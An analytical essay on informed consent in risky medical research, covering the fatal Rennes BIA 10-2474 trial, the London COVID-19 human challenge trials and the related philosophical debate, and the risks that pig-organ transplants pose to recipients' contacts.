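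Bial did have an argument for 50 mg. In the 10 mg group, repeated doses had raised exposure to about 1.7 times that of a single dose. If the same ratio held at 50 mg, daily dosing would expose volunteers to as much of the drug as a single dose of

50 × 1.7 = 85 mg,

and six people had already taken 100 mg at once without serious trouble.

This works only if the body clears large doses as efficiently as small ones. The committee found signs that it did not. Exposure rose faster than the dose, and in some participants given 50 mg the drug was still building up on the fifth and sixth days. Results from the 20 mg group might have revealed the problem, but the protocol let the companies choose the next dose before those results were ready. Bial disputed the committee's reading. D'Autume and Duhamel said they could not settle the disagreement, but they still judged that choosing 50 mg was not cautious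 enough.

Exactly how the drug caused the injuries remained uncertain. According to ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (2016), it probably did something beyond blocking FAAH. It was not very selective, since it blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug. According to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose*, the US regulator later found that other FAAH inhibitors did not share the toxicity of BIA 10-2474.

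It seems that nobody could have predicted this particular brain injury. But Bial could still have tested the drug against more enzymes, or asked why volunteers should take ten times the dose that already worked. Neither the regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the dose steps. Of the 72 drug trials this ethics committee reviewed between 2013 and 2015, 55 came from Biotrial, and d'Autume and Duhamel worried that such familiarity could make the committee less vigilant.

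One member of the ethics committee asked for the information sheet to show the planned range of doses. Biotrial declined to submit revised sheets for approval after choosing the doses, because the schedule was too tight. A doctor told volunteers their own dose orally, and they signed without seeing the dosing plan.

### The sixth dose

Whether the seven remaining volunteers should have been told about the hospital admission is a separate question. Even if the injury was unforeseeable on 6 January, Biotrial knew by the evening of 10 January that a man who had taken the drug for five days was in hospital with neurological signs.

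In the consent form, Biotrial told volunteers that the drug carried unknown risks and promised to share any significant new information that might affect their willingness to continue. d'Autume and Duhamel found that Biotrial broke this promise. They held it responsible for two major failings: it did not find out how the man was before it dosed the other volunteers, and it did not inform them and ask them to confirm their consent. They held both companies responsible for a third major failing, which was telling the regulator late.

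Biotrial rejected the finding on consent. It argued that:

- no significant new medical information existed at 8:00, because the man's decline became clinically apparent only after 9:00
- no law required investigators to seek new consent after every adverse event, and they first had to establish that the drug had caused it
- the law made the ethics committee responsible for checking that participants had been informed and had confirmed their consent
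- the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep Biotrial informed

The second argument has some force, because volunteers in early trials often get headaches, and a trial that stopped to renew everyone's consent after each one would be unworkable. But a night in hospital is more serious than a headache, and volunteers can weigh a suspected cause as well as a proven one. The third argument is mistaken because checking that a duty has been carried out is different from carrying it out.

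The first and last arguments depend on the fact that Biotrial did not ask. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back, that the hospital had not called, and that "nobody asked the question". The ANSM committee inferred from Biotrial's giving the sixth dose that it had not at first thought a link possible, but the transfer letter suggests otherwise. D'Autume and Duhamel added that Biotrial should have sought fresh consent even if the man's condition had been stable.

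The other seven volunteers already knew that he had been unwell. They did not know that a doctor suspected the drug, or that the people about to dose them had no news from the hospital. Biotrial could have explained both in a minute, and it needed to tell all seven because nobody had yet revealed which two were on the placebo.

We can't tell whether refusing the sixth dose would have spared anyone. The five volunteers on the drug had each already taken 250 mg, and the sixth dose brought that to 300 mg. The man who died had taken only five doses. Still, the volunteers were entitled to decide whether to take another dose, even if refusing would have come too late to help.

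Biotrial also claimed that the inspectorate had not given it a fair hearing and that investigators had tried to exert "pressure", according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien. The health minister gave it a month to produce an action plan or lose its authorisation for phase 1 trials. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the inspectorate did not think the failings justified suspending that authorisation as a precaution. Prosecutors had opened a preliminary inquiry in January 2016. The inspectorate's findings are administrative and do not establish that either company was guilty of a crime or liable for damages.

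### How long consent to an unknown risk lasts

In Bromwich and Millum's imaginary trials, withholding a known risk undermines consent, and an unknown risk can become known overnight. On 6 January the volunteers accepted that the drug might harm them in ways nobody could describe, but by 11 January Biotrial could describe one of those harms. The earlier warning about unknown risks no longer covered it, so consent to an unknown risk lasts only until the risk becomes known.

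The old consent can lapse before the researcher is certain that the drug caused the harm. If she had to prove the cause first, participants would keep taking the drug while a warning would be most useful to them. She also cannot extend the old consent by avoiding news of the harm, and negligent ignorance is no excuse. Biotrial could have learned of the harm with an early-morning telephone call.

But fresh consent would not have been enough. D'Autume and Duhamel cite research suggesting that volunteers in early trials may under-report side effects and tend to carry on once they have started, so a volunteer asked just before a dose might well say yes. With one man in hospital and his illness unexplained, Biotrial should have withheld the dose even if the other volunteers agreed to take it, and asked them again only if it had good reason to resume.

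### Who reports, who stops and how fast

Under French rules in 2016, an investigator who saw an adverse event had to notify the sponsor, which then had to notify the regulator and the ethics committee. Bial had delegated much of this reporting to Biotrial, but their contract did not clearly divide the work.

| Task | Who could or had to do it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report an unexpected serious reaction that killed someone or threatened life | Sponsor, or the company acting for it | Without delay, and within 7 days |
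| Report any other unexpected serious reaction | Sponsor, or the company acting for it | Without delay, and within 15 days |
| Report a new fact that might endanger participants | Sponsor, or the company acting for it | Without delay |
| Stop dosing one person, a group or everyone | Sponsor or investigator | At any time |
| Leave the trial | Participant | At any time |
| Inform participants and ask them to confirm consent | Investigator, with the ethics committee checking | None specified |

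Biotrial made its formal report on 14 January, three days after dosing stopped, although the inspectors also list a 13 January email announcing the decision to end the trial. Biotrial relied on the seven-day limit and said the halt was only a precaution. The inspectors replied that stopping the drug was a safety measure, so the companies had to report the reason for it without delay, but they conceded that the rules were vague.

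These deadlines are meant to let a regulator protect people in this trial and others like it, but they are far too slow to protect someone whose next dose is less than eleven hours away. Participants therefore need to be told before their next exposure, whether that is a month away or the next morning.

Researchers should ask participants for consent again after a serious event that the drug may have caused, a change in the dose or procedures that makes the trial riskier, or a new result from elsewhere, such as an animal study showing that the drug causes cancer. They usually should not ask again after a mild, expected side effect.

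People who have finished taking the drug still need to be told about the harm, even though they can no longer refuse the drug. From 15 January the hospital contacted the 84 earlier volunteers, starting with those who had taken the highest doses, and offered them a neurological examination and a brain scan. By April the ANSM committee knew of no abnormality in them that was likely to be related to the drug. The five survivors who had taken the sixth dose got less attention at first, and the inspectors found that Biotrial should have monitored them more closely once dosing stopped, with repeated neurological examinations.

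### What the 2017 guideline added

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, Health Minister Marisol Touraine said the regulator had followed the existing rules but that those rules needed strengthening. The European Medicines Agency's revised guideline on first-in-human trials took effect in February 2018.

The trial's stopping rules distinguish "severe" reactions from "serious" ones. A severe reaction is intense enough to prevent someone's normal activities. A serious reaction kills, endangers life, causes lasting disability or requires a hospital stay.

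| Subject | Rennes protocol | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Dose steps | Mostly doubling, with a larger jump from 20 to 50 mg | Smaller steps where effects rise steeply or the estimates are uncertain, adjusted as human data arrive |
| Highest dose | 100 mg, with no revision after 5 mg proved almost enough to block FAAH | A justified maximum, which takes account of the dose that fully blocks the target |
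| Severe reactions | No further dose increases if at least four of the eight people in a group had the same kind | Stop dosing if two people in a group have one, of whatever kind |
| One serious reaction | No instruction | Stop dosing if the drug is at least a possible cause |

The Rennes threshold for severe reactions was even weaker than it looks, because two of the eight people in each group took a placebo. In practice, four of the six people on the drug might have had to fall ill to meet it. Even then, the protocol only required the companies to stop raising the dose, and did not specify whether people already taking the drug should continue.

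The guideline's advice on dose steps would also have applied to this drug. The ANSM committee found that BIA 10-2474 went from blocking almost none of the enzyme to blocking nearly all of it over an unusually narrow range of concentrations, which under the guideline is a reason to raise the dose in small steps. Bial would also have had to explain what it expected to learn at 50 mg.

The rule on a single serious reaction would have made the most difference on the night of 10 January. One of Biotrial's participants was in hospital, and its own doctor had mentioned a possible link with the drug in a letter. Under the 2017 rule, that would have been enough to cancel the next morning's dose without waiting for a scan, a diagnosis or a call from the hospital. The guideline is not law, and sponsors can depart from it if they justify it. The rule also relies on an investigator to admit that the drug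 might be to blame.

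## Coronavirus challenge trials: can consent to unknown risk be valid?

In a challenge trial, unlike the TGN1412 and Rennes trials, investigators infect healthy volunteers on purpose, to follow the infection from its first hours or find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Recent challenge trials had used infections that doctors could cure or that pass on their own, such as malaria and seasonal flu. When scientists proposed infecting volunteers with the coronavirus in 2020, COVID-19 was a few months old and had no cure, and nobody knew its long-term effects. Several critics doubted that anyone could give informed consent to being infected with it.

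### The first trial

The first trial began in London the following year. According to the Science Media Centre, it received ethical approval in February 2021, and its partners included Imperial College London, the government's Vaccine Taskforce and the company hVIVO. Britain was already vaccinating the public by then, so the trial came too late to speed up the first vaccines. Its purpose was to study early infection and develop a method for later vaccine and drug trials.

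Killingley, Mann and colleagues report the results in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*. They enrolled 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 with no sign of earlier infection. They screened out people with known risk factors for severe COVID-19, using medical histories, body mass index, blood tests, lung function tests and chest X-rays. A specialist ethics committee approved the plan. The medicines regulator was also consulted, but the rules for clinical trials did not apply because the researchers were testing a virus, not a medicine.

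Each volunteer received the same small dose of virus as nose drops and stayed in a separate room under 24-hour medical monitoring. The researchers gave people the virus in stages, much as the Expert Scientific Group had recommended after TGN1412. They began with three volunteers and then added seven. These ten were due to receive remdesivir, an antiviral drug, as soon as two swabs in a row showed the virus. After an independent safety board had reviewed the results, the researchers dropped this precaution, first for three more volunteers and then for the remaining 23.

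Two volunteers had developed antibodies before they received the virus, so the main analysis covers the other 34. Eighteen of them (53%) became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and seven had a temperature above 37.8°C. Nobody had a serious adverse event or needed the rescue treatment.

The most common lasting effect was a disturbed sense of smell. Twelve of the infected volunteers noticed some change, and nine lost their sense of smell completely for a time. Eleven still had a disturbance after 28 days and five after 180 days, but only one of those five still did badly on a smell test. That person identified 31 of 40 smells before infection, 9 on day 11 and 23 on day 180.

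Imperial College London's information sheet for its next study, *COVHIC002 Coronavirus Human Infectious Challenge Study* (2023), describes the later follow-up. One person still had a reduced sense of smell nine months after infection, but it recovered by the end of the one-year study. The volunteers had also taken daily tests of reasoning, memory and reaction time. On a minority of these, mainly tests of memory for objects, the infected group scored slightly lower on average than the uninfected group. Researchers found this difference only because they had decided in advance to test for it. No volunteers reported related symptoms, and Imperial said it was unclear what the difference meant.

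The absence of serious events is reassuring, but 18 infections are too few to measure a rare harm. Even if the true rate of serious events were 15%, a group of 18 would still have none about one time in twenty. The evidence that young adults seldom die of COVID-19 came from the general population, not from this trial. The trial would also be hard to repeat in Britain, because more than 99% of UK adults now have antibodies to the virus, according to Imperial College London's *Development of a SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant human infection challenge model (COVHIC002)* (2023).

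### What Imperial told later volunteers

Imperial has since planned two more studies, both in vaccinated people. The sheets quoted below were written for those studies, so they are not evidence of what the first 36 volunteers read.

| | COVHIC001 | COVHIC002 | COVHIC003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Early strain | Delta | Omicron EG.5.1 |
| Date | From 2021 | Sheet of October 2023 | Sheet of July 2026 |
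| Volunteers | 36, unvaccinated, aged 18–29 | Up to 120, vaccinated, aged 18–30 | Up to 38, vaccinated, aged 18–50 |
| Minimum quarantine if infected | 14 days after the virus | 14 days after the virus | 10 days after the virus |
| Follow-up | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |

In the COVHIC002 sheet, Imperial told volunteers that it was "not possible to predict completely accurately the risks to you", then listed what it did know. It asked readers to picture Wembley Stadium with 90,000 infected people, of whom at most one would die and between 3 and 18 would go to hospital. It explicitly named stroke, permanent disability and death. By contrast, the final TGN1412 sheet apparently did not mention the cytokine storm that the trial's designers were watching for.

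Imperial College London's web page for COVHIC003 is more explicit about the distant future, stating that it is "not possible to fully predict all potential risks", including long-term ones, because people have only had this virus since late 2019. Imperial's *COVHIC003 Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises that a doctor will tell volunteers about any new information on the variant, and that those who continue will sign an updated consent form. But it also says that Imperial does not expect any relevant new information. That is hard to reconcile with the web page, and a volunteer who reads both could fairly ask which one reflects the researchers' view.

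The shorter follow-up of six months may be enough for a familiar virus in vaccinated people, but in the first trial it would have ended before the last volunteer recovered their sense of smell. It would also miss any harm that first appears later.

A volunteer in COVHIC002 who became infected had to stay in her room, without visitors, for at least 14 days after receiving the virus. If she wasn't infected, she could leave on day 10 and return for daily checks. She could withdraw at any time, but Imperial would "very strongly" encourage her to stay until she was no longer contagious, partly to protect people she might infect. If she withdrew but stayed, the research procedures would stop and the safety checks would continue. If she left, she might lose access to the rescue treatment, and Imperial would keep the data it already had.

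Withdrawing could not rid a volunteer of the virus, just as it could not remove TGN1412 from the men's blood. But the payment terms were fairer. The full study paid at least £4,500, and someone who left early would still be paid for the days and visits she had completed. Imperial also held insurance under which an injured volunteer could claim compensation without proving fault.

### Three ways to miss a risk

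*Informed consent to HIV cure research* (Bromwich and Millum, 2017) addresses whether consent is valid when volunteers are told that some risks are unknown, using a harder example than COVID-19. In some early trials of possible HIV cures, researchers ask people whose daily pills already control the virus to stop taking them and accept an experimental treatment, such as a transfer of genetically modified cells. The volunteers probably won't benefit, and the treatment might give them cancer.

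They present three cases with a volunteer, Darius, and a researcher, Aaliyah. In the first two, which match the imagined trials in the opening section, Darius's consent is valid if nobody knows about one of the risks of the gene transfer, but invalid if Aaliyah knows about it and doesn't tell him.

In the third case, Aaliyah explains every risk clearly. Darius understands what the gene transfer involves, but he has already made up his mind and stops listening before she reaches the last risk. Bromwich and Millum argue that his consent is still valid. He is no more ignorant than in the first case, and Aaliyah has withheld nothing, so she has no illegitimate control over his choice.

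A researcher can take control of the decision without lying. Suppose Aaliyah writes that the transfer carries a risk of "off-target mutagenesis". She has disclosed the risk, but most readers won't know what it is or how serious it might be. Bromwich and Millum think this also undermines consent, because Darius never had a fair opportunity to understand. This holds even if Aaliyah means no harm, provided she is responsible for withholding or misrepresenting something she could expect to matter to him.

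### Must the volunteer understand?

On the standard view, participants must understand what researchers have to disclose, so Darius's consent in the third case is defective. Many real participants would fail the same test. Bromwich and Millum cite interviews in which 96% of people in early cancer trials thought they had been well informed, but only 31% understood the purpose of the research.

A defender of this view might reply that the first case proves less than it seems to. Requiring people to understand a risk unknown to science would be absurd, because nobody can, but people can understand a risk that the researcher has just explained. So perhaps Darius has to grasp what Aaliyah knows. Bromwich and Millum ask why he should. Aaliyah also has incomplete knowledge, and it would be odd if the validity of his consent depended on how much she happened to have learned.

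This is a good answer to the claim that Darius must know everything Aaliyah knows, but it does not rule out a more modest requirement. The first two cases show that illegitimate control can invalidate consent, but they don't show that it is the only thing that can. A volunteer might fail to understand some basic fact about a study even though the researcher explained it well.

Bromwich and Millum do require the participant to understand the acts he is agreeing to, but not the purpose or the risks. The challenge trial shows how hard it can be to separate an act from its risks. Suppose a volunteer understands that a nurse will put drops in his nose, but he wasn't listening when she said the drops contained a live virus. It is unclear whether the virus is part of the act or one of its risks, but surely he has not agreed to be infected, even though nobody deceived him. So a volunteer needs to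 know enough about an act to recognise what kind of danger it involves, even if he doesn't know the details.

The two views differ less in practice than in theory. Bromwich and Millum distinguish valid consent, which researchers must obtain, from a good decision, which researchers should try to help people reach. For risky trials with few participants, they recommend a one-to-one discussion and a test of understanding, even though a person who fails the test may still have given valid consent. Imperial planned a similar process for COVHIC002, in which staff would go through the sheet with each volunteer, give her a break and then check her understanding with a quiz before she signed.

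### The case for going ahead in 2020

*Why continuing uncertainties are no reason to postpone challenge trials* (Steel, Buchak and Eyal, July 2020) responded to the critics by defending trials that would give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose all of them to the virus. Nearly 30,000 people, including one of the three philosophers, had offered to take part through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

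Their answer to the worry about consent is that researchers have to tell volunteers their best current understanding, and say so if they are very uncertain. If informed consent needed nearly complete knowledge, most research would be impossible. Steel and colleagues go further and claim that consent can be valid even if the researchers' understanding is "completely wrong".

Steel and colleagues also consider people with some hidden vulnerability. A few healthy young patients had died of strokes, perhaps because of an unidentified gene. If so, some volunteers would be in much greater danger than average. They reply that when nobody can tell who these people are, researchers should treat everyone as facing the average risk, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug that very rarely causes a severe reaction. That seems right, provided researchers use whatever clues they have. In COVHIC002, Imperial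 excluded people whose relatives had been in hospital with unexpectedly severe COVID-19, which might screen out some people with inherited risks before anyone has found the genes.

The hardest objection is that the risk of death is uncertain. One estimate put it at 0.03% for infected people in their twenties, or about 1 in 3,300. Steel and colleagues call this a best guess based on sparse data. To illustrate the uncertainty, they suppose that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.3%. A cautious critic might insist on planning for the top of that range, or of a wider range that extends above 1%, a limit some ethicists have proposed for research. The trial would then have to wait for better data.

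Steel and colleagues think such caution is appropriate when someone decides on behalf of a child or an adult who cannot decide for herself. They think a competent adult may decide how to treat uncertainty about a risk, just as she may decide how much risk to take, as long as her method is reasonable. She can assume the worst and stay at home, or go by the best estimate and enrol, and a committee that stopped her from enrolling would be overreaching. New data had already lowered the estimate to 0.007%.

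Later evidence does not suggest that the first guess was much too low. Imperial's figure of at most one death in 90,000 assumes that vaccination prevents 95% of severe disease. Without the vaccine, the figure would be at most about 20 in 90,000, or 0.022%.

But there is a flaw in the claim that relying on the best guess is neutral. Steel and colleagues say that the true risk could turn out to be higher or lower, so the uncertainty is symmetrical. In their range, the top figure is ten times the best guess and the bottom figure is a tenth of it, so an error upwards would matter far more. If the three figures were equally likely, the average risk would be

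(0.003% + 0.03% + 0.3%) ÷ 3 = 0.111%,

which is nearly four times the best guess. Equal weights are only an assumption, and 0.111% is still low enough that a reasonable person might enrol. Still, a volunteer who wants to be neutral should ask for the average and not for the most likely figure.

The range also covers only deaths. In 2020 scientists could debate the fatality rate, so death was a known harm with an uncertain probability. But nobody could give a range for effects that might appear after several years, because nobody had been infected that long ago. Choosing how cautiously to treat a range therefore could not help a volunteer weigh those effects.

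### Ignorance and error

Keren and Lev (2020), in *Uncertainty, error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines*, agree that people can give valid consent when a lot is unknown, but they object to the phrase "completely wrong". Someone who knows she lacks information can allow for it, for example by asking for more monitoring or by refusing, but she cannot allow for a belief being false while she thinks it is true.

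Suppose a researcher unknowingly gives volunteers a misleading description of the trial, and they agree only because of it. Keren and Lev think the researcher may be blameless, but the consent is invalid. They ask what the person in charge should do if she discovers the mistake before the trial starts. Clearly she should not go ahead until she has corrected it and asked the volunteers again, which suggests that their first consent was not good enough.

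Besides asking whether valid consent is possible, a committee therefore has to ask how likely the volunteers' consent is to be valid, and whether that is likely enough. Keren and Lev do not give a figure or say whether the trials should have gone ahead. They argue only that researchers are more likely to misdescribe a trial of a new disease than one of a well-understood disease, and that Steel and colleagues ignored this.

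In a later article, *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (2022), Keren and Lev call the harmless kind of ignorance, in which a person has no belief either way, "suspending ignorance". They conclude that valid consent requires much less knowledge than the usual account suggests. They therefore agree with Bromwich and Millum about unknown risks, but for a different reason, and the two accounts lead to different conclusions in other cases.

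| Case | If understanding is required | If the researcher's control matters | If error matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows of the risk, and the researcher warns that unknown risks may exist | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| The researcher hides a known risk | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid if he agrees because he thinks the list is complete |
| The researcher explains a risk, but the participant stops listening | Invalid if the risk is important | Valid | Probably valid if he knows he missed something |
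| The researcher honestly gives a false account | Depends on whether he must understand the sheet or the facts | Probably valid | Invalid if he agreed only because of the mistake |

Keren and Lev did not discuss Darius, so most entries in the last column are inferences from the distinction between ignorance and error. The last row matters most for a new disease. Bromwich and Millum describe another volunteer, Luis, who hopes to be the one who is cured, although the trial is very unlikely to cure anybody. They accept that his consent could be valid if the researchers gave him a fair opportunity to understand. His consent looks doubtful on Keren and Lev's account, since a false belief seems to be his reason for enrolling.

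Keren and Lev have the stronger argument about honest mistakes. A volunteer might agree to a 1 in 3,300 chance of death when the actual chance is 1 in 330, which she would have refused. Bromwich and Millum can explain why a researcher who also believed the lower figure did not defraud her. That is a reason not to blame the researcher, but it does not show that the volunteer accepted the risk she actually ran.

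One problem for their account is that nearly every information sheet for a new disease contains some mistake, and nobody can tell in advance which mistakes matter. Estimates of the risk of long COVID are an example. HIC-Vac, a research network, gave a risk of 1% for healthy volunteers aged 18 to 30. In its 2023 sheet, Imperial gave 1% to 2.5% for people of that age, but expected a lower risk in screened volunteers. Someone who read the lower figure may have been misinformed, but she might well have enrolled even if she had read the higher one. Keren and Lev avoid the worst of this problem by counting a mistake only if the person would have refused without it.

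Researchers can also prevent some errors by admitting uncertainty. Suppose one information sheet for a trial gives the risk of death as 0.03%, while another gives 0.03% as the best guess and explains that the true risk could be ten times higher or lower. If the true risk is 0.2%, a reader who trusts the first sheet has a false belief about her risk, but a reader who trusts the second only lacks the exact figure, and knows that she lacks it. If the true risk is 2%, both readers are mistaken, because the range was wrong too. Steel and colleagues wanted researchers to disclose the range, so in practice they are closer to Keren and Lev than the exchange suggests.

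The committee must then judge how reliable the range is. It could ask how many infected people of the volunteers' age the estimate is based on, whether independent groups got similar results, and how much recent estimates have changed. The estimate fell from 0.03% to 0.007% within months, which was good news but also showed how unstable the numbers were. Starting with a few people also helps. In the London trial, researchers could check their expectations against the first three infections before exposing the rest, so they were less likely to misinform later volunteers about the early course of the disease. They could not check the long-term effects this way without waiting years.

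### Does research on consenting adults need a ceiling?

Even if a volunteer's consent is valid, the risk may be too high for researchers to impose. Steel and colleagues describe two prominent proposed limits on the risk of death in research with competent adults. One is the risk of dying from donating a kidney, and the other is 1%. They accept these limits "for present purposes" without defending them.

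At the time, transplant specialists usually put the risk of death for living kidney donors at about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, far below the 1% limit. That was also the best guess for COVID-19 in people in their twenties. Steel and colleagues expected the volunteers to do better than other people their age because they would be healthy and have excellent care. The risk per volunteer was also lower than the risk per infection, since the London dose infected only about half of those who received it. But if the true fatality rate had been 0.3%, the trial would probably have met the 1% limit but exceeded the kidney limit.

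The argument against any ceiling on risk is that adults may risk their lives for good causes. People climb dangerous mountains for pleasure, and a volunteer who helps to end a pandemic has a much better reason. Bromwich and Millum see nothing suspect in joining a risky trial out of a sense of duty to others, and they think that letting people do so helps them live by their own values. A ceiling would turn away the most committed volunteers when the research was most valuable.

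Bromwich and Millum also supply part of the reply. They assume that nobody has a right to take part in an early HIV cure trial, so researchers may turn away a person who has given valid consent. Unlike a ban on climbing, a ceiling on research risk therefore limits what researchers may do to other people and leaves volunteers free to take their own risks.

Keren and Lev's argument gives another reason for a ceiling, though they don't draw this conclusion. If some consent will turn out to be invalid and nobody can tell whose, a ceiling limits how much the people who gave it can lose. Volunteers may also be more optimistic than average, and so more likely to have underestimated the danger. Steel and colleagues briefly mention the problem of recruiting "hyperoptimistic" people, but argue that a person who relies on the best guess is not hyperoptimistic.

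A limit on each person's risk can also obscure the chance that someone in the trial will die, as the Royal Statistical Society warned after TGN1412. The figures below are simple calculations that treat each infection as independent.

| Risk of death per infection | Chance of at least one death in 18 infections | Chance of at least one death in 100 infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
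| 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 17% | 63% |

If each infection carried a 1% risk of death, a trial that infected 100 people would probably kill at least one of them. This is easy to overlook when the risk is given as a percentage for each volunteer. Some trials might be important enough to justify a probable death, but a committee should approve one only if it is prepared to defend the trial after a volunteer dies.

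Someone also has to decide which estimate to compare with the ceiling. Steel and colleagues let volunteers choose how to treat the uncertainty, but a volunteer cannot make this choice for a committee. A footnote in their paper describes a very pessimistic woman who treats the risk as more than 1% but wants to enrol anyway, out of altruism, while the researchers' best guess is below 1%. They admit that they disagree among themselves about whether the ceiling excludes her.

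It seems better to keep the two decisions separate. The committee should compare the ceiling with a cautious estimate, near the top of the credible range, because it is protecting people who may have been misinformed. Below that ceiling, volunteers can rely on their own estimates, however optimistic or pessimistic. The woman in the footnote could then enrol if the committee's cautious estimate was under 1%, whatever her own estimate. Under a 1% limit, the trial could have gone ahead on the illustrative range, which tops out at 0.3%. If a wider range had pushed the cautious estimate above 1%, the trial would have had to wait. If a faster vaccine would have saved many lives, far more people could have died because of the delay than the trial would have put at risk.

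## Pig-organ transplants: consent that also binds and exposes others

Volunteers in the London challenge trials carried a known virus, and the researchers quarantined them so they would not pass it on. A patient who receives a pig's kidney might carry a virus that nobody has identified for years while living at home. She can consent to the risk to her own body, but she cannot consent for her husband, the nurses who take her blood, or the people they go on to meet.

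Xenotransplantation is the transplant of living cells, tissues or organs from one species to another. Surgeons are trying it because there are too few human organs. *The first 'across the bridge'* (Kounang, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, about 80% of them for a kidney, and that only about 40% of dialysis patients survive five years. Companies edit the genes of donor pigs to make the human immune system less likely to reject their organs.

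### How a pig virus could spread

People already catch infections from farm animals and pets. The U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001) gives two reasons why a transplant could be more dangerous. The living animal tissue bypasses the body's natural barriers, and the patient takes drugs that suppress her immune system. A virus that doesn't normally infect humans might therefore survive in her and spread to her close contacts, then to others.

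The main concern in 2001 was porcine endogenous retrovirus, which pigs carry in their DNA. Two variants infected human cells in the laboratory. Human serum can destroy the virus, but the virus becomes resistant after a single passage through human cells. In October 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted all trials of pig tissue until sponsors had developed sensitive tests for the virus and consent documents that explained the laboratory finding. Infection with this retrovirus is a known harm with an uncertain probability, but pigs may also carry viruses that no one has discovered.

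The Public Health Service compares the danger to HIV. People with HIV can infect others for years before they fall ill, and scientists took several years to identify the virus as the cause of AIDS. A pig virus that behaved the same way could become established in the population before the first transplant recipient had symptoms. At a federal workshop in 1997, scientists broadly agreed that nobody could yet say how likely recipients were to catch an animal infection.

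### The virus in David Bennett's heart

In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a pig's heart into David Bennett, a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure. According to the review *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation*, he had been on a heart-lung machine for 48 days and was not eligible for a human heart. The FDA authorised the operation under expanded access, which lets seriously ill patients receive unapproved treatments outside a trial.

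The heart worked well for 47 days. On day 20, doctors found DNA from porcine cytomegalovirus in Bennett's blood, although the donor pig had tested negative. The heart failed on day 49, and he died on day 60 after doctors withdrew life support.

The virus was one of three suspected causes of the damage to the heart. *Current challenges in xenotransplantation* lists the others as rejection by Bennett's own antibodies and a reaction to donated human antibodies, which doctors had given him because his own levels were low. Mohiuddin, Singh and colleagues (2023) reported the case in *Graft dysfunction in compassionate use of genetically engineered pig-to-human cardiac xenotransplantation*, where they wrote only that the reactivated virus "possibly initiated a damaging inflammatory response".

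The virologist Joachim Denner goes further in *How Does a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, Induce a Xenozoonosis* (2025), stating that the virus contributed to Bennett's death. His best evidence comes from earlier experiments on baboons. Those given infected pig hearts survived no more than 30 days, while two given uninfected hearts survived 182 and 195 days, according to *How, where and when to screen for porcine cytomegalovirus (PCMV)* (Halecker, Hansen and colleagues, 2022). These results make it plausible that the virus contributed, but researchers cannot tell from a single patient how much each of the three possible causes of damage mattered.

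Even if the virus helped to kill Bennett, it does not follow that he could have infected anyone else. *Physiological basis for xenotransplantation from genetically modified pigs to humans* reports that investigators found the virus active in the pig heart but detected no viral activity or replication in his own organs. The virus could therefore have damaged the transplant without infecting human tissue. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, maintains that it does not infect human cells at all.

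The case is still worrying for third parties, because the screening missed a known virus. The team had tested the pig with a nasal swab, but the nasal inflammation that the virus causes typically appears in young pigs. Denner, who helped to develop other tests for the virus, says that suitable methods had existed since 2016. If he is right, better testing could have caught this virus before the operation, but no such test exists for an undiscovered virus.

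### What recipients have to do

The Public Health Service guideline is not legally binding, but the FDA regulates these trials and can stop one it considers too risky. Under the guideline, the team should explain the following before the patient agrees.

| Subject | What the guideline recommends | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Regular examinations for life, even if surgeons remove the organ | Recipient |
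| Stored samples | Several sets around the time of the operation, yearly sets for two years, then one every five years for life | Recipient |
| Medical records | Long-term access for public health agencies | Recipient |
| Donation | No giving of blood, tissue, breast milk, eggs or sperm, indefinitely | Recipient and some contacts |
| Close contacts | The recipient tells them about the risk, how to reduce it, and the need to report unexplained illness | Recipient and contacts |
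| Hospital stays | Possible isolation | Recipient |
| Death | A complete autopsy | Recipient and family |

The contacts who should not donate include the recipient's sexual partners, people who share a razor or toothbrush with her, and health workers repeatedly exposed to her blood.

Hospitals should keep the samples for 50 years after the transplant, partly because some human viruses stay hidden for decades. They should also keep samples from the pig and link the two sets of records. If a recipient develops an unexplained illness in 2040, investigators could test her old blood to find out when the infection began and the pig's blood to find out where it came from. The non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS, 2025) supported both the 50-year rule and the linked records in comments to the FDA.

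This is a lot to ask of someone who is very ill. In *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, the International Xenotransplantation Association favours separate stages of consent: first to being approached by the researchers, then to evaluation and education, and finally to the operation. It also favours educators who have no stake in whether the patient enrols. That could work for someone on dialysis, who usually has months to decide, but Bennett was on a heart-lung machine and had much less time.

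### Can a recipient leave?

Participants in American research may withdraw at any time. Federal guidance that Denner quotes requires investigators to stop all research procedures, such as drawing blood, on a person who withdraws completely. A UK Biobank participant who withdraws puts nobody at risk, but a transplant recipient who refuses further tests might have an infection that those tests would have caught.

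Denner thinks this conflict hardly exists in practice. Recipients need drugs for life to prevent rejection, so they have to keep seeing their doctors. He argues that someone who stopped would lose the organ and die, and would then no longer endanger anyone.

That may be true of hearts, but not of kidneys. Tim Andrews, a 66-year-old from New Hampshire, received a pig kidney in January 2025, had it removed in October, and went back to dialysis. Patients like him no longer need drugs to protect the pig organ, and they can live for years. The guideline still calls for lifelong monitoring because they might have caught an infection before the removal. They would probably keep seeing doctors, but a dialysis clinic has no medical reason to test them for pig viruses or to store their blood until the 2070s.

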